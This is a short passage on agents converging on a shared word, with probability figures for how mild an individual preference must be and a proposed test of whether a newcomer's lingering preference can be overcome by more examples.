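The preference also has to be mild. If 24 agents each choose the favoured word independently with a probability of 0.6, they will all choose it only about once in 200,000 attempts, but at a probability of 0.99 this will happen about 79% of the time.

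Real agents may fall between these hypotheses. If a newcomer's use of a word it initially disfavoured rose from 40% to 70% and stopped there, its original preference would probably still be affecting its choices. Researchers could then give it a longer record of the community's behaviour. If its use of the word rose further, it had probably needed more evidence; if not, the preference may be too strong for examples alone to overcome.
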